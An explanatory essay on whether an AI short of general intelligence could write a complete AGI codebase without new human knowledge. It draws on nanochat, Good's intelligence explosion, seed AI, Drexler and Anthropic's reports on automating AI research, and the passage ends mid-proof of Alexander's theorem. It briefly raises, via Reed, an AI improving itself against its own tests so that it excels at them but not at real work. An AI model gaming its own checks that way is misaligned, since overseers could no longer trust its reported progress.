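# Could an AI short of general intelligence write the full code of an AGI without new human knowledge?

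## What the test asks and what an AI codebase contains

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do roughly any intellectual task a capable person can, including learning new ones. To gauge how near AGI is, forecasters sometimes ask whether an AI system short of AGI could write all the code for one without new human knowledge. If so, the remaining work is engineering that machines can do. Otherwise, people still have something to contribute, most likely ideas that nobody has had yet.

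Definitions of AGI vary. The preface to *Artificial General Intelligence*, an early book from 2007, calls general intelligence "not a fully well-defined term". It loosely describes AGI systems as having a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, and being able to solve complex problems in a variety of contexts and learn to solve new ones. The ability to learn matters most for the test. A pre-AGI system is any system that does not meet this description, however strong it is in particular fields. A program that proves theorems no living mathematician could prove is still pre-AGI if it cannot learn an unfamiliar job the way a competent new employee does.

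### The three conditions

The test requires that a pre-AGI system write the code, that the code be complete, and that people add no knowledge after a fixed date.

The test is whether an AI short of general intelligence could write an AGI's code, and so whether it takes general intelligence to do so. If the author could itself be an AGI, the answer would clearly be yes. *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (2020), a paper on machines that create other machines, begins by inferring that an AGI should be able to do the programming that produced it, since it is at least as intelligent as the people who wrote it. Few people would dispute this, but it applies only to authors that are already general.

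The codebase of an AI system is all the source code needed to build, train, evaluate and run it. To pass the test, an AI must write all of that code, and the result must run from end to end without a person filling in gaps. A tool that writes 95 percent of a codebase has assisted rather than authored it, and has not shown that it could write the rest, because the missing 5 percent may be the hardest part.

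The test bans new human knowledge after a set date, say the end of 2026. The AI may use every paper, textbook and public program that exists by then. Afterwards people may keep the chips powered, but they may not supply ideas, methods or judgements. A researcher who looks at two failed experiments and says that one of them deserves another week has added knowledge, even without writing any code. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* reported around the start of 2026 that skilled people still set the goals for AI coding systems, designed the experiments and decided which changes counted as progress. If people did any of this after the date, it would break the condition.

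A pre-AGI system still passes the test if it discovers a method it needs that no human has thought of. A pass would therefore prove that the code could be written without waiting for people to learn more, but not quite that people already knew enough in 2026. For a forecaster, the two conclusions are nearly equivalent.

The three conditions are clear enough to classify some real cases, though all of them are imprecise, and one line of criticism holds that they are too imprecise for anyone to score the test. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel describes meeting many people at the AGI-26 conference in San Francisco who were attempting something very close to the test. They had set groups of agents (AI models that work over many steps and use tools, for example to run code) to download existing research papers and combine them into an AGI codebase.

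Goertzel thinks the approach has promise but will not work in that form. A component that performs well in a small trial seldom performs well at full scale until somebody has adjusted the algorithm, rethought how it represents knowledge and reworked its connections to neighbouring components. Doing this for dozens of components at once is intractable, according to Goertzel, who proposes adding one mechanism at a time, comparing the new system with its predecessor under matched conditions, then keeping, shelving or rejecting the mechanism. People would answer questions when the agents got stuck, choose the next direction for the architecture and interpret puzzling results. This may be a good way to build an AGI, though Goertzel calls that a hypothesis still to be demonstrated. It would fail the test because every answer to a stuck agent would add human knowledge after the date.

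### What a forecaster would learn from it

If a pre-AGI system passes the test, the arrival of AGI depends on things that forecasters can measure and project: how fast agents write and debug code, how many chips are available, and how long a training run takes. If AGI instead requires an idea that no one has had yet, forecasters have no comparable trend to project, because discoveries come at irregular times.

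A failure would be harder to interpret than a pass. The system might fail because an idea is missing, or because all the ideas exist but it lacks the skill to combine them, in which case a good human team might still write the code. Forecasters who treat a failure as evidence of missing ideas need some way to rule out the second explanation.

The test is related to two broader ideas, automated AI research and recursive self-improvement. Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of AI development, from writing code to choosing experiments. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls this AI R&D automation. It comes in degrees, and people may continue to steer it. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, distinguished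 between the two in October 2025. Scientific American quotes him as saying that self-improving AI had not arrived, but "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy" had. The test requires more than improving bits, because the AI author has to write the whole of the next system, but less than recursive self-improvement, because it has to do so only once.

### The parts of a codebase, in order

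The systems most people have in mind as the forerunners of AGI are large language models, programs that take a stretch of text and estimate what comes next. A small public example of the code for one is *nanochat*, which Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, released in October 2025 as teaching material for his education startup. *Want to build your own chatbot for $100?* (Goldman, 2025) reports that anyone with a single server of AI chips and about $100 can use it to make a miniature ChatGPT. The code is 8,304 lines in 44 files, or 333,989 characters. That is about 83,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, and a current model can take in all of it at once.

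**Data preparation.** The first part of the code gathers text and turns it into numbers. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens and gives each a number. nanochat trains its own tokenizer using a little code in the language Rust; nearly all its other code is in Python. leerob warns in *Understanding AI*, a plain-language guide, that collecting and cleaning the data is much more complex than copying websites, and that poor text yields poor predictions. nanochat avoids most of this work by downloading a public collection that others had already filtered.

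**Model definition.** This code specifies how many layers of arithmetic the model has, what each layer computes and how the layers connect. The arithmetic depends on weights, which are numbers the model learns in training and which account for most of its abilities. The definition fixes how many weights there are and where each one goes, but their values start out more or less random.

**The training loop.** This part sets the values. The code feeds the model a batch of text, has it assign a probability to every possible next token, and checks how much probability went to the token that really came next. The quantity to reduce is the average surprise:

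L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁; θ)

θ stands for all the weights, xₜ for the token at position t and N for the number of tokens. L would be zero for a model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1. After each batch, the code moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers L. In the simplest version, the rule is θ ← θ − η∇L, where ∇L is the slope of L with respect to each weight and η sets the size of the step. The code repeats this step for many thousands of batches. Practitioners call this long first run pretraining.

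Training on one chip would take too long, so the code **distributes the work over many chips**. nanochat runs on a single machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip processes a different slice of the text, and the chips combine their corrections before updating the weights. The largest models don't fit on one chip, so engineers also have to split the model itself across thousands of chips, keep them all busy and recover when one breaks down. nanochat doesn't need the code for this, so it is a poor guide to how much code a leading company maintains.

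**Post-training** is everything done after pretraining to make a model useful, since a freshly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Nanochat first trains the model on 568,000 examples, including conversations and test questions, then on a smaller set of good answers. An optional third stage trains it on arithmetic word problems by trial and error, with a reward for correct results. In the scores published with the code, the model correctly answered 2.5 percent of a standard set of school-level word problems after the first stage, 4.6 percent after the second and 7.6 percent after the third. These results are dismal by the standards of commercial models, but larger developers follow broadly the same sequence of stages.

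**Evaluation.** Those percentages come from the evaluation code, which gives the model test questions and marks its answers. Without it, neither a person nor a machine could tell whether a change had helped. Suitable tests already exist for chatbots but may not exist for AGI. Goertzel reports that when his group began planning its improvement loop, it found that it had no set of tasks for measuring progress towards general intelligence. The group tried to devise simple, elegant tests but failed, and ended up with a large collection of simulated environments, including a maze, a robot garden and a virtual science laboratory. An AI that had to write a complete AGI codebase would also have to solve this problem.

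The last part, serving, loads the trained weights, generates replies one token at a time and shows them on a web page.

*Nanochat* (Wang, 2026) describes a later version of the codebase, from March 2026, whose 24-layer model beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on a composite benchmark called CORE. One of the model's unusual features is a set of "value embeddings", tables at every other layer in which it looks up extra numbers for each token. They hold about 55 percent of the model's weights but add almost no arithmetic. A lookup table takes very little code, and the valuable part is knowing that it is worth adding and where. If the test's date had been October 2025, a person who told the AI to try value embeddings would have broken the ban on new human knowledge, even if the technique had already been published, because choosing it is itself a judgement.

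### What the code leaves out

A codebase in this sense excludes data, weights and hardware. Willison (2025) reports that Karpathy's *nanochat* trains a model on about 24 gigabytes of web text, roughly 70,000 times the size of the code, and that the resulting model has about 561 million weights, or some 67,000 per line of code. No programmer writes these weights, so there is no model to talk to until someone runs the code on the data to produce them.

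Running the code takes hardware. The recorded nanochat run took 3 hours and 51 minutes on the eight-chip machine, which Willison says rents for around $24 an hour. At that rate, the run costs a little over $90. Running the code for a leading company's models costs far more, and a person or an AI that had written the code for an AGI would not know whether it worked until someone had paid to run it.

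nanochat also depends on a good deal of outside code. PyTorch, a free library, supplies the mathematical operations and runs them efficiently on the chips, and the file that lists nanochat's outside packages is 2,004 lines long. Most programmers would still call nanochat complete, since anyone can download the packages. An AI taking the test could presumably use them too, since they exist before the date.

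The nanochat codebase implements a small chatbot in a few thousand lines, which suggests that the quantity of code is not the obstacle. A system that could only produce more code of the same sort would produce a larger chatbot. Nobody knows what code would make an AGI, or how many lines it would take.

### Good's machine and the seed AI

Nobody has established who first posed the test, and it has no standard wording. The idea behind it, that machines might take over designing machines, is much older.

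Its best-known statement is a 1965 passage by the British mathematician I. J. Good, reproduced in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

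Good's argument starts from a machine that is already better than people at everything. In the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the paper that contains the passage, he wrote that designing the first such machine will require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. He guessed that it would contain a vast artificial neural network. In his view, people would have to do the new thinking for the first machine, and machines would take over from the second generation onwards. The test is whether machines could take over one generation sooner, by designing the first one.

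The "seed AI" comes closer to that. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: AI*, a message to an internet mailing list, claimed to have invented the term and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite its code and architecture. It would redesign itself to be more intelligent, then use that intelligence to redesign itself again, until it reached the limits of its hardware or became clever enough to develop nanotechnology. According to the seed AI entry on the discussion site LessWrong, such a program would probably begin with minimal intelligence and reach the human level only after many rounds. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, notes that people in the field have long seen self-improvement as an easier path to true AI, which was part of its appeal.

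A seed AI can thus start well below human level, as can the AI taking the test. But LessWrong's entry classes the seed as an AGI from the outset, though a weak one, and human programmers have to write it, so the first version already contains whatever insight general intelligence requires. The seed also works on itself, whereas a pre-AGI system taking the test could write a program quite unlike itself and would need to understand only that program, not its own workings.

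J. S. Hall, in a paper on self-improving AI, separates two abilities that these older arguments tend to conflate. If humans can create a mind equal to their own, that mind can create another equal, but this does not mean that either can keep improving itself without limit. Good and Yudkowsky needed unlimited improvement, or something near it, for their conclusions. The test requires only one step up, in which a system that is not general creates one that is, but Hall's reasoning about equals does not show that this is possible.

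## The case that existing knowledge and automated engineering are enough

People who expect a non-general AI to build an AGI rely on some or all of four claims. The first is that AI advances mostly by enlarging systems that already work and fixing whatever breaks. The second is that machines can do this work because they can check the results. The third is that an AI doing it must be very good at AI development but can be poor at everything else. The fourth is that the finished system gets its breadth from training, so a narrow system can produce a broad one. These claims come from people with different purposes, one of whom saw little reason to build an AGI.

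### Scaling up and fixing what breaks

In the May 2026 essay *Automating AI Research*, Clark describes how the field usually advances. Researchers take a system that performs well and scale up some part of it, such as the training data or computing power. When something breaks at the larger size, they work out an engineering fix and scale up again. Much other research consists of running known experiments with different settings, and software can choose which settings to vary.

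Occasionally someone has an idea that changes the field. Clark's examples are the transformer, which is the arrangement of layers in nearly all large language models, and the mixture of experts, which divides a model into parts and uses only some of them for each token. Clark thought AI could not yet invent radical new ideas but might not have to, because even fairly uncreative systems could keep improving AI, only more slowly.

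Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* also argues that "paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart" and that most progress in between comes from scaling something, seeing what breaks and trying again. In one example of this repair work, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave the problem to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, with very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix, all in about two hours.

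The two opinions are not independent, since Clark wrote the Anthropic report with Marina Favaro. Both texts also come from inside a company that sells such systems. Their account of past progress is plausible, but neither text measures how much of it came from scaling and repair and how much from ideas. The two are also hard to separate. Nanochat's value embeddings, for example, are hardly a new paradigm, but they were still an idea someone had to think of. An AI taking the test would need a steady supply of such small ideas, even if it never needed a large one.

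Also, even if progress toward AGI rarely requires a major new idea, it may still require one. Suppose that a thousand steps separate today's systems from AGI, of which 999 are routine and one takes an idea as large as the transformer. Almost all of the progress would be routine, but an AI capable only of routine work would still fail.

Clark's wording suggests a reply to this. He describes the big ideas as ones that made AI dramatically more efficient in its use of resources. A developer who lacks such an idea can sometimes buy more chips instead. If all the missing ideas are of that kind, an uncreative AI could reach AGI late and at great expense, which would still count as success. The reply fails if some missing idea would provide an ability that existing methods cannot, however many chips the developer buys. The success of scaling so far cannot rule that out, because it covers only the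 abilities that scaling has already produced.

### Work that machines can check

Engineering suits automation because an agent can often check whether it has succeeded. It can change the code, run it and keep the change if the score improves, and it can repeat this thousands of times without asking anyone. Developers can also train a model on such tasks by rewarding correct results, as nanochat's optional third stage does with arithmetic.

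Anthropic gives each of its new models a test that follows this pattern. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. People set the goal and the measure of success in advance, and the model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. By April 2026, Anthropic's best model was achieving speedups far beyond what a skilled researcher manages in a working day.

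Clark has doubts about how far such results extend. Some of his evidence concerns kernels, the code that maps operations such as matrix multiplication onto particular chips, and he warns that kernels suit AI unusually well because success is so easy to verify. AI has also produced new results in mathematics and computer science, but he worries that these fields may be exceptions too. Further successes in mathematics do not fully answer that worry, because software can check a formal proof line by line but cannot check most research decisions that way.

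Good checks of this kind exist for most parts of nanochat. A test can confirm that the tokenizer reproduces the original text, or measure whether code that distributes work over many chips keeps them busy. The training loop reports the average surprise L after every batch. But L measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower value does not show that the model has become better at learning an unfamiliar job. In an AGI codebase, automatic checking would therefore be weakest in the evaluation code, where the author, like Goertzel's group, has to decide what counts as success for the system as a whole.

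Anthropic draws a related distinction between engineering and research. Engineering covers writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training runs. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. The report rates Claude as at least as good as skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but finds large gaps when Claude has to choose the goal. People still contribute research taste, the skill of judging which problems, experiments and results are worth pursuing.

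According to the report, AI development would keep accelerating even if Claude never acquired good taste, because each researcher could direct far more work than before. That may be true, but a laboratory where people only chose directions would still fail the test, even though it might build an AGI very quickly. To pass, the AI has to make those choices itself or replace them with trial and error on a huge scale.

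### A specialist as the author

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the fullest account of AI development without a general agent in charge. Drexler proposed that advanced AI would take the form of "comprehensive AI services", many separate systems that each do a bounded job for a person or another program. Some of these services develop new services.

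Drexler argues that AI research fits this scheme because it already consists of separate jobs: devising training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for good model designs, and designing chips. The jobs are loosely coupled, so a system can do one well while knowing little about the others, and none requires "universal competence". Such a development system could produce an AGI but would not need one in order to work.

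Drexler argues in three steps that the automation of this work can become nearly complete:

1. Advances in AI will make it possible to automate all human tasks, bit by bit.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
3. Advances in AI will therefore make it possible to automate those parts as well.

The conclusion follows from the three steps, but Drexler offers the first as a hypothesis, and none of them has a date. The test requires machines to take over the last piece of AI research before the first AGI exists, but all three steps could be true even if people build the first AGI and it then takes over whatever research is left.

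Drexler gives a separate reason to expect automated AI development to come before general intelligence. Any system that could improve itself into a general intelligence would first need strong AI development skills. Its owners would notice those skills and use them in ordinary development work, without waiting for the system to become good at anything else. This point about incentives is sensible, but it applies only if AI development skills can mature before other skills.

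Drexler's model still relied on people. By 2019 software could already search for better training settings, rules for updating weights and network designs. But people had to define the range of possibilities to search, and Drexler expected that work, along with fundamental innovations in model design, to depend on human insight "for some time to come". He thought people would gradually move from technical work to describing tasks and judging performance. Both kinds of work would add new human knowledge, which the question rules out.

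Drexler wanted to show that nobody needs an AGI, because a large enough set of services could do anything an AGI could do. He was not trying to show that machines could write one. He defined general intelligence as the open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. By that definition, a complete set of AI-developing services would be general, so it could not serve as the pre-AGI author in the test. An incomplete set could still qualify, provided it covered everything AI development requires.

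A bolder version of the idea appears in *AI Specialized in ML Training Could Create ASI*, a short LessWrong post by a self-described beginner. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability. The post starts from two of DeepMind's specialised systems, AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Both are far better than people in their fields and use less computing power than a large language model. The post argues that an equally efficient system specialised in training AI models could speed up AI development enormously without being general. The writer could find no flaw in this reasoning but wondered why DeepMind had not built such a system, if it is possible and so much more useful than a Go player.

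The likely answer is that AlphaGo and AlphaFold had something to learn from that AI development lacks. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so AlphaGo could play millions of games against itself. AlphaFold learned from an archive of protein structures that laboratories had spent decades working out. No archive of successful AGI codebases exists, and practice is expensive. At about $90 per nanochat training run, a million runs would cost about $90 million and teach the system only how to build very weak chatbots.

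Companies have built AI systems that program well by training one model on text of every kind and then giving it extra training in code. The result is much broader than AlphaGo, though it may still fall short of AGI. This undermines the idea that the AI writing the AGI's code would be a narrow specialist, but the test requires only that any abilities it lacks are ones that AI development does not require. A model may qualify even if it cannot run a kitchen or manage a difficult employee, but it probably has to be able to learn from a surprising experiment.

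Leopold Aschenbrenner's report *Situational Awareness* maintains that rapid progress requires automating only AI research, not every kind of work. According to *Situational Awareness Summarized—Part 2*, this well-known argument explains how AGI leads to superintelligence, and its automated researchers build on an earlier "drop-in remote worker". The argument therefore does not support the claim that a specialist AI could write an AGI, because its researchers appear only after AGI exists.

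### Breadth from training

A narrow AI can write a system with broad abilities only if the breadth comes from somewhere other than the AI itself. In present-day AI, most of it comes from the training data. Nanochat's training formula, for example, doesn't refer to history, cooking or French. The model learns these subjects from web text that no member of its development team could have read in full, so a programmer who knows no French can still write the training loop for a model that can write French.

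Drexler explains this by separating learning from competence. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly, and an expert for performing well. AI developers routinely separate the two when they use a learning algorithm to train a system, since the trained system often contains no such algorithm. This separation is easy to miss because learning and competence go together in people, so we naturally assume that a builder must possess whatever it builds into its product.

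This works well for knowledge that people have written down. The strongest challenge concerns skills. Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that AI systems become good at what they get to practise, and that for most jobs the training text contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the work. Code is the main exception, because a program in a public archive is the work itself. For other jobs, Reed compares current methods to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

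Developers now fill some of the gaps with practice environments, simulated tasks in which a model acts and receives a reward. Reed describes how Mechanize, a company that builds them, has one engineer spend a week building an environment to correct one observed failure. If that is typical, some of a model's breadth comes from the people who write its environments. Post-training and evaluation code are part of the codebase, so a narrow AI writing the code would have to write practice tasks and grading rules in fields it does not understand.

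Building ten thousand environments at a week each would take one engineer about 200 years, but a large group of agents could do it quickly, so the amount of work is not much of an obstacle. Reed's deeper objection is that an AI shut inside a data centre could not tell a faithful environment from a misleading one. If it improved itself against its own tests, it would become very good at those tests but not necessarily at real work. He reports that maintainers of real software would reject almost half the solutions that automatic graders accept on a standard coding test. Some of the necessary information also does not exist yet, because customers and voters reveal what they want only when offered a choice.

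Reed concludes that broad ability will come from putting AI to work throughout the economy, though he admits that his claim about missing data is partly a guess. He doubts that automated research would *rapidly* produce superintelligence, but the test has no deadline and requires only the code, not the data. An author could write a program that gathers experience from real work after its release, without knowing in advance what the program will learn.

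Reed anticipates this answer and doubts that isolated researchers could develop a good enough learning program, because they would have no varied set of real problems on which to compare versions. His argument is weaker here, because people have already recorded many kinds of problems, including games, languages, engineering failures and scientific data. A researcher can withhold some of these from a learning program and later test how quickly it masters them. They would be imperfect substitutes for a new job in a real office, but they would give an automated researcher some basis for comparing versions.

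### How long the code would be

Another reason to think the task manageable is that the code for AGI may be short. John Carmack, the programmer behind the video game *Doom*, said in a 2022 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *John Carmack*, that it would likely be "tens of thousands of lines of code, not millions of lines of code". One person could conceivably write that much, but could not write a new web browser or operating system. In a later interview, Dallas Innovates' *John Carmack's 'Different Path' to Artificial General Intelligence*, he estimated "a few tens of thousands of lines", compared with 20 to 30 million for the Chrome browser and around 20 million for Twitter.

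Carmack has two reasons. First, a person's DNA holds less than a gigabyte of information, and he estimates that the part specifying the brain is about 40 megabytes, which is not tightly packed. A short set of instructions can therefore grow into an intelligent brain. Second, the core code of AI systems such as GPT-3 and AlphaFold is only thousands of lines long, although it depends on a large framework of other software.

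nanochat, which came later and is also only thousands of lines long, bears out the second reason. The DNA figures support a looser limit than Carmack's. nanochat averages about 40 characters a line, so 40 megabytes of similar code would be roughly a million lines. To get down to 30,000 lines, one has to assume that about 97 percent of the genetic instructions for a brain are padding or have no use in a computer. That could be so, but the size of the genome does not establish it. DNA also works only inside a living cell, and a brain needs years of experience, so the comparison leaves out the biological counterparts of the framework and the training data.

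Even if Carmack is right about the length, a short program may be very hard to find. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are 10²⁰⁰ possible texts of just 100 characters. The argument does establish the modest but useful point that a single agent could keep a program of that size in view, so a large team of programmers would not be necessary.

Carmack told Dallas Innovates that AGI is "not a simple matter of engineering" and that about half a dozen insights were still missing. But he also thought that, with hindsight, people would find clear forerunners of all the remaining steps in the existing literature, including work from the 1990s and earlier that failed for lack of computing power. If he is right, an AI short of general intelligence could write the code without anyone making a new discovery. It can read far more papers than any person, so it would be well placed to pick out the right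 ones and combine them. People at AGI-26 had agents attempt much the same thing with published papers. Carmack himself was still working on fundamental unsolved problems in 2025, according to Amii's summary of his talk, *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025).

### Whether AGI will resemble today's systems

The case depends most on the claim that AI advances by scaling and repair. If that holds all the way to AGI, the AI writing the code needs no large new idea, and agents much like today's might finish the job. But if scaling and repair stop being enough at some point before AGI, the other claims cannot make up for it, because even a tireless, specialized AI with excellent tests and only a short program to write would not know what to write.

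This claim also depends more than the others on AGI being a larger or better-trained version of what exists now. Clark judges that the pieces are in place to automate "the production of today's AI systems", meaning the engineering side of AI development. He expects that models will also need to become more creative as they grow if they are to push the frontier forward themselves. If no model has trained its own successor by the end of 2028, he will conclude that the current approach has some fundamental deficiency and that people will have to invent a way past it. Anthropic likewise describes a future in which progress stalls until a new idea replaces the transformer, though it considers this unlikely because no ability it can measure has yet levelled off.

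*Foom & Doom 1*, an essay on the possibility of a sudden leap in AI, treats the human brain as proof of what is possible, as Carmack does, but expects AGI to come from a new kind of system that needs very little computing power to train. In that case, practice at building ever larger language models might be poor preparation for writing an AGI. The scaling loop could run for years without leading to one, even if the code is short and the hardware cheap.

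A more specific difference is that an AGI must be able to learn new jobs after release, while nanochat's weights stop changing when its training ends. Drexler observes that developers can release an AI system in a fixed form that performs without learning. Today's models can learn some things from the text they are given, and perhaps enough learning of that kind would be sufficient. If not, the AGI's codebase would need a component for which nanochat offers no pattern, one close to the core of what makes the system general.

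One version of the affirmative case relies less on an AGI resembling earlier systems. Suppose that after the fixed date each AI system writes a slightly better successor, with no human help, until one of them is an AGI. The system that wrote the first AGI was not itself an AGI. Each step can be small, though the hundredth system may look nothing like the first. The sequence could still stall, or produce better and better chatbots that never become general. Even if it did produce an AGI through small steps, a critic could reasonably ask whether the system that wrote it was already general, since the two would differ only slightly.

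## The case that any system able to write an AGI would already be one

In a chain of AI systems that each write a slightly better successor, the system that wrote the first AGI may already have been general. Some critics argue that any system able to write an AGI must already be general, whether or not it belongs to such a chain, because designing a general mind requires every faculty that makes a mind general. They conclude that no system could pass the test, since one without those faculties would fail to write an AGI, and one with them would already be an AGI, which the test's first condition rules out.

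The critics claim that only an AGI could write an AGI. This is the converse of the familiar claim that an AGI should be able to write one, and neither implies the other. Every marathon runner can walk a mile, for example, but that doesn't mean everyone who can walk a mile is able to run a marathon. The critics therefore need a separate reason to think that writing an AGI takes full generality.

### General intelligence as all or nothing

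*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a 2023 LessWrong essay on why AGI would be hard to make safe, argues that AI short of AGI could not contribute new safety research. The same reasoning applies to research on building an AGI. The essay holds that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, "with nothing in-between". General intelligence here means the ability to form new concepts for an unfamiliar situation and plan with them straight away, without much trial and error.

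The essay illustrates the lack of this ability with a small sum. A language model told that the made-up word "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asked for 3 plus vulpnftj answers 2. It has probably never seen the word, so it has learned something, but only by putting a new name into an existing routine for variables. The essay describes a huge tree of such routines, running from arithmetic up to mathematical reasoning in general, with similar trees for philosophy and physics. The model looks general because it has a routine that fits almost any question. But training built the tree, and on this account the model cannot add a new branch by itself.

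The essay argues that specialising in AI research would not avoid the problem, because research does not stay within a fixed set of concepts. Different fields of mathematics deal with objects that behave in drastically different ways, and anyone who invents a new field has to master concepts that did not exist before. On this view, a system that can master new concepts in one field has the machinery to do so in any field, so an automated researcher is either an AGI or unable to contribute anything new. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, another LessWrong essay, states the opposite premise, that AI research is "a narrower task than AGI", when describing a plan that it doubts. Drexler's model of separate AI services also depends on that premise.

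The argument holds only if writing an AGI requires concepts that the system forms for itself, and if the ability to form them in one field carries over to every other. If Carmack is right that old papers already contain forerunners of all the missing steps, the system might only need to recombine existing ideas. On the second condition, AI has already produced new results in mathematics, though Clark thought it could not yet invent radical new ideas. That looks like an intermediate state, which the essay says does not exist.

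A defender could answer that such systems are already AGIs, only weak ones. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* allows for AGIs whose general component has few resources and is rarely in control. But it also says that nobody can reliably tell a weak AGI from an advanced pre-AGI system by its behavior. Anyone who claims that a system must have been general because it wrote an AGI therefore has no independent evidence, and the claim risks becoming true by definition.

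Another, more direct argument for the critics' conclusion is that a system able to write an AGI could get any intellectual task done by writing one and handing over the task, so perhaps it already has every ability that matters. But until the AGI has been written and run, the system may be unable to learn an unfamiliar job. Its only remedy would be a long development project and an expensive training run. Similarly, we wouldn't call a programmer a competent accountant just because they could write good accounting software in a year.

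### The comparison with Turing-completeness

Defenders of a sharp threshold often compare it to Turing-completeness in the theory of computing. A set of rules for manipulating data is Turing-complete if, given enough memory and time, it can carry out any computation that any computer can. The term is named after Alan Turing, who in 1936 described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. A device with a fixed amount of memory is not Turing-complete. For example, it can check whether the brackets in a formula match, but only if they are nested to a limited depth, because it needs memory to count them. With an endless tape and suitable rules for using it, the device could check any formula and also run every other program.

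In January 2023, two LessWrong commenters debated whether general intelligence is comparable to Turing-completeness, under the post *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*. One argued that a system slightly short of Turing-completeness is dramatically more limited than a Turing-complete one, and that the same is true of AGI. In this view, an AGI has a complete set of cognitive features from which it can build any other ability, and a system that lacks some of them is fundamentally less capable, however close it seems. The commenter conceded some fuzziness, including over whether AI could do significantly useful research before it became general. That concession weakens the argument considerably, because a pre-AGI system would have to do useful research to write an AGI without new human knowledge.

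The other commenter replied that people are universal in the sense that they can think up new ways to solve problems, evaluate them and adopt the ones that work, but that most of their methods come from long trial and error and from copying others. A language model that reasons step by step in writing might do the same. The commenter thought one could probably build an AGI of this sort out of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model available at the time, though it would be uneconomical. Such an AGI would therefore probably exist well before research and development began to grow explosively.

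The second commenter also asked how anyone could tell that a system which seemed universal but had set off no intelligence explosion was not universal. The first suggested having it learn a board game it had never seen, about as complex as chess, from a written explanation of the rules. A pre-AGI system should play worse than an average person who learned the game the same way. If it played as well and no explosion followed, the threshold view would be wrong. The first commenter doubted, however, that anyone could make sure the game was different enough from every known one.

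The reply about text-davinci-003 weakens the circularity argument because it sets a low standard for generality. If a clumsy program built around a 2022 model is already universal, then any system that can write an AGI will certainly be universal too, but so will many systems that could not do an ordinary job. Definitions of AGI differ, but the AGI in this test has to do roughly what a capable person can do, and a system can be universal in principle while falling far short of that. The circularity argument works only if it applies the same standard to the system writing the code and the AGI it produces.

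In a related objection, a commenter on *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* pointed out that very simple systems can be Turing-complete. One example is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off, in which a table of eight entries determines each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours.

The essay's writer said in the same comments that general intelligence is a planning method that requires Turing-completeness, and that it is all or nothing because Turing-completeness is. A commenter replied that general-purpose computers became Turing-complete decades ago, and that researchers have since combined them with planning programs in many ways without a sudden leap in ability. The writer's inference is also faulty, because an ability can come in degrees even if one of its prerequisites is all or nothing. Professional drivers need a licence, which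 a person either has or doesn't have, but they still vary in skill.

Another commenter proposed a different mathematical picture, the sum of a geometric series:

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

The sum is 2 when r is 0.5, 5 when r is 0.8 and 10 when r is 0.9, and it becomes infinite when r reaches 1. There is a real threshold, but the sum grows large before r reaches it. If intelligence behaves like this, a system could be extremely capable without being general, and such a system might be able to write an AGI. Nobody has shown that intelligence follows either picture.

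### A theorem about machines that create machines

Samuel Alexander's *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* seems to give the critics firmer support. It proves that, under certain assumptions, a machine that creates another machine without help must be more intelligent than the one it creates.

Alexander measures intelligence with ordinals, which extend the counting numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on into the infinite. The smallest infinite ordinal is ω, followed by ω + 1 and so on. He assigns ordinals to the programs in the smallest set that contains a program whenever it contains everything that program prints. The value of a program p in this set, written |p|, is the smallest ordinal greater than the values of all the programs it prints.

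A program that stops without printing anything belongs to the set and has the value 0. A program that prints this program has the value 1, and a program that prints the value-1 program has the value 2. A short loop that runs forever, printing every program in this sequence, has the value ω. A program that prints the loop has the value ω + 1.

Alexander then scores truthful machines, which are machines that know only true things. The score of such a machine X, written |X|, is the smallest ordinal greater than |p| for every program p that X knows to be in the set. He argues that a high score takes creativity, because any machine that understands one technique for writing such programs can repeat it, so getting much further requires a new technique.

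The theorem concerns a truthful AGI, X, that creates another truthful AGI, Y, and knows both Y's code and the fact that Y is truthful. It states that |X| > |Y|. The proof has four steps:

1. Imagine ordering Y to spend eternity listing the largest programs it can think of that belong to the set.
2. X knows Y's code, so it can write a program P that prints exactly this list. To do so, X pastes Y's code into a simulator, which it never has to run.
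3. X knows that Y is truthful, so it knows that everything on the list belongs to the set. P therefore belongs to the set as well, and X knows this.
4. The value of P is the smallest ordinal above everything on Y's list, which is Y's score. X's score has to exceed the value of every such program it knows, including P, so |X| > |Y|.

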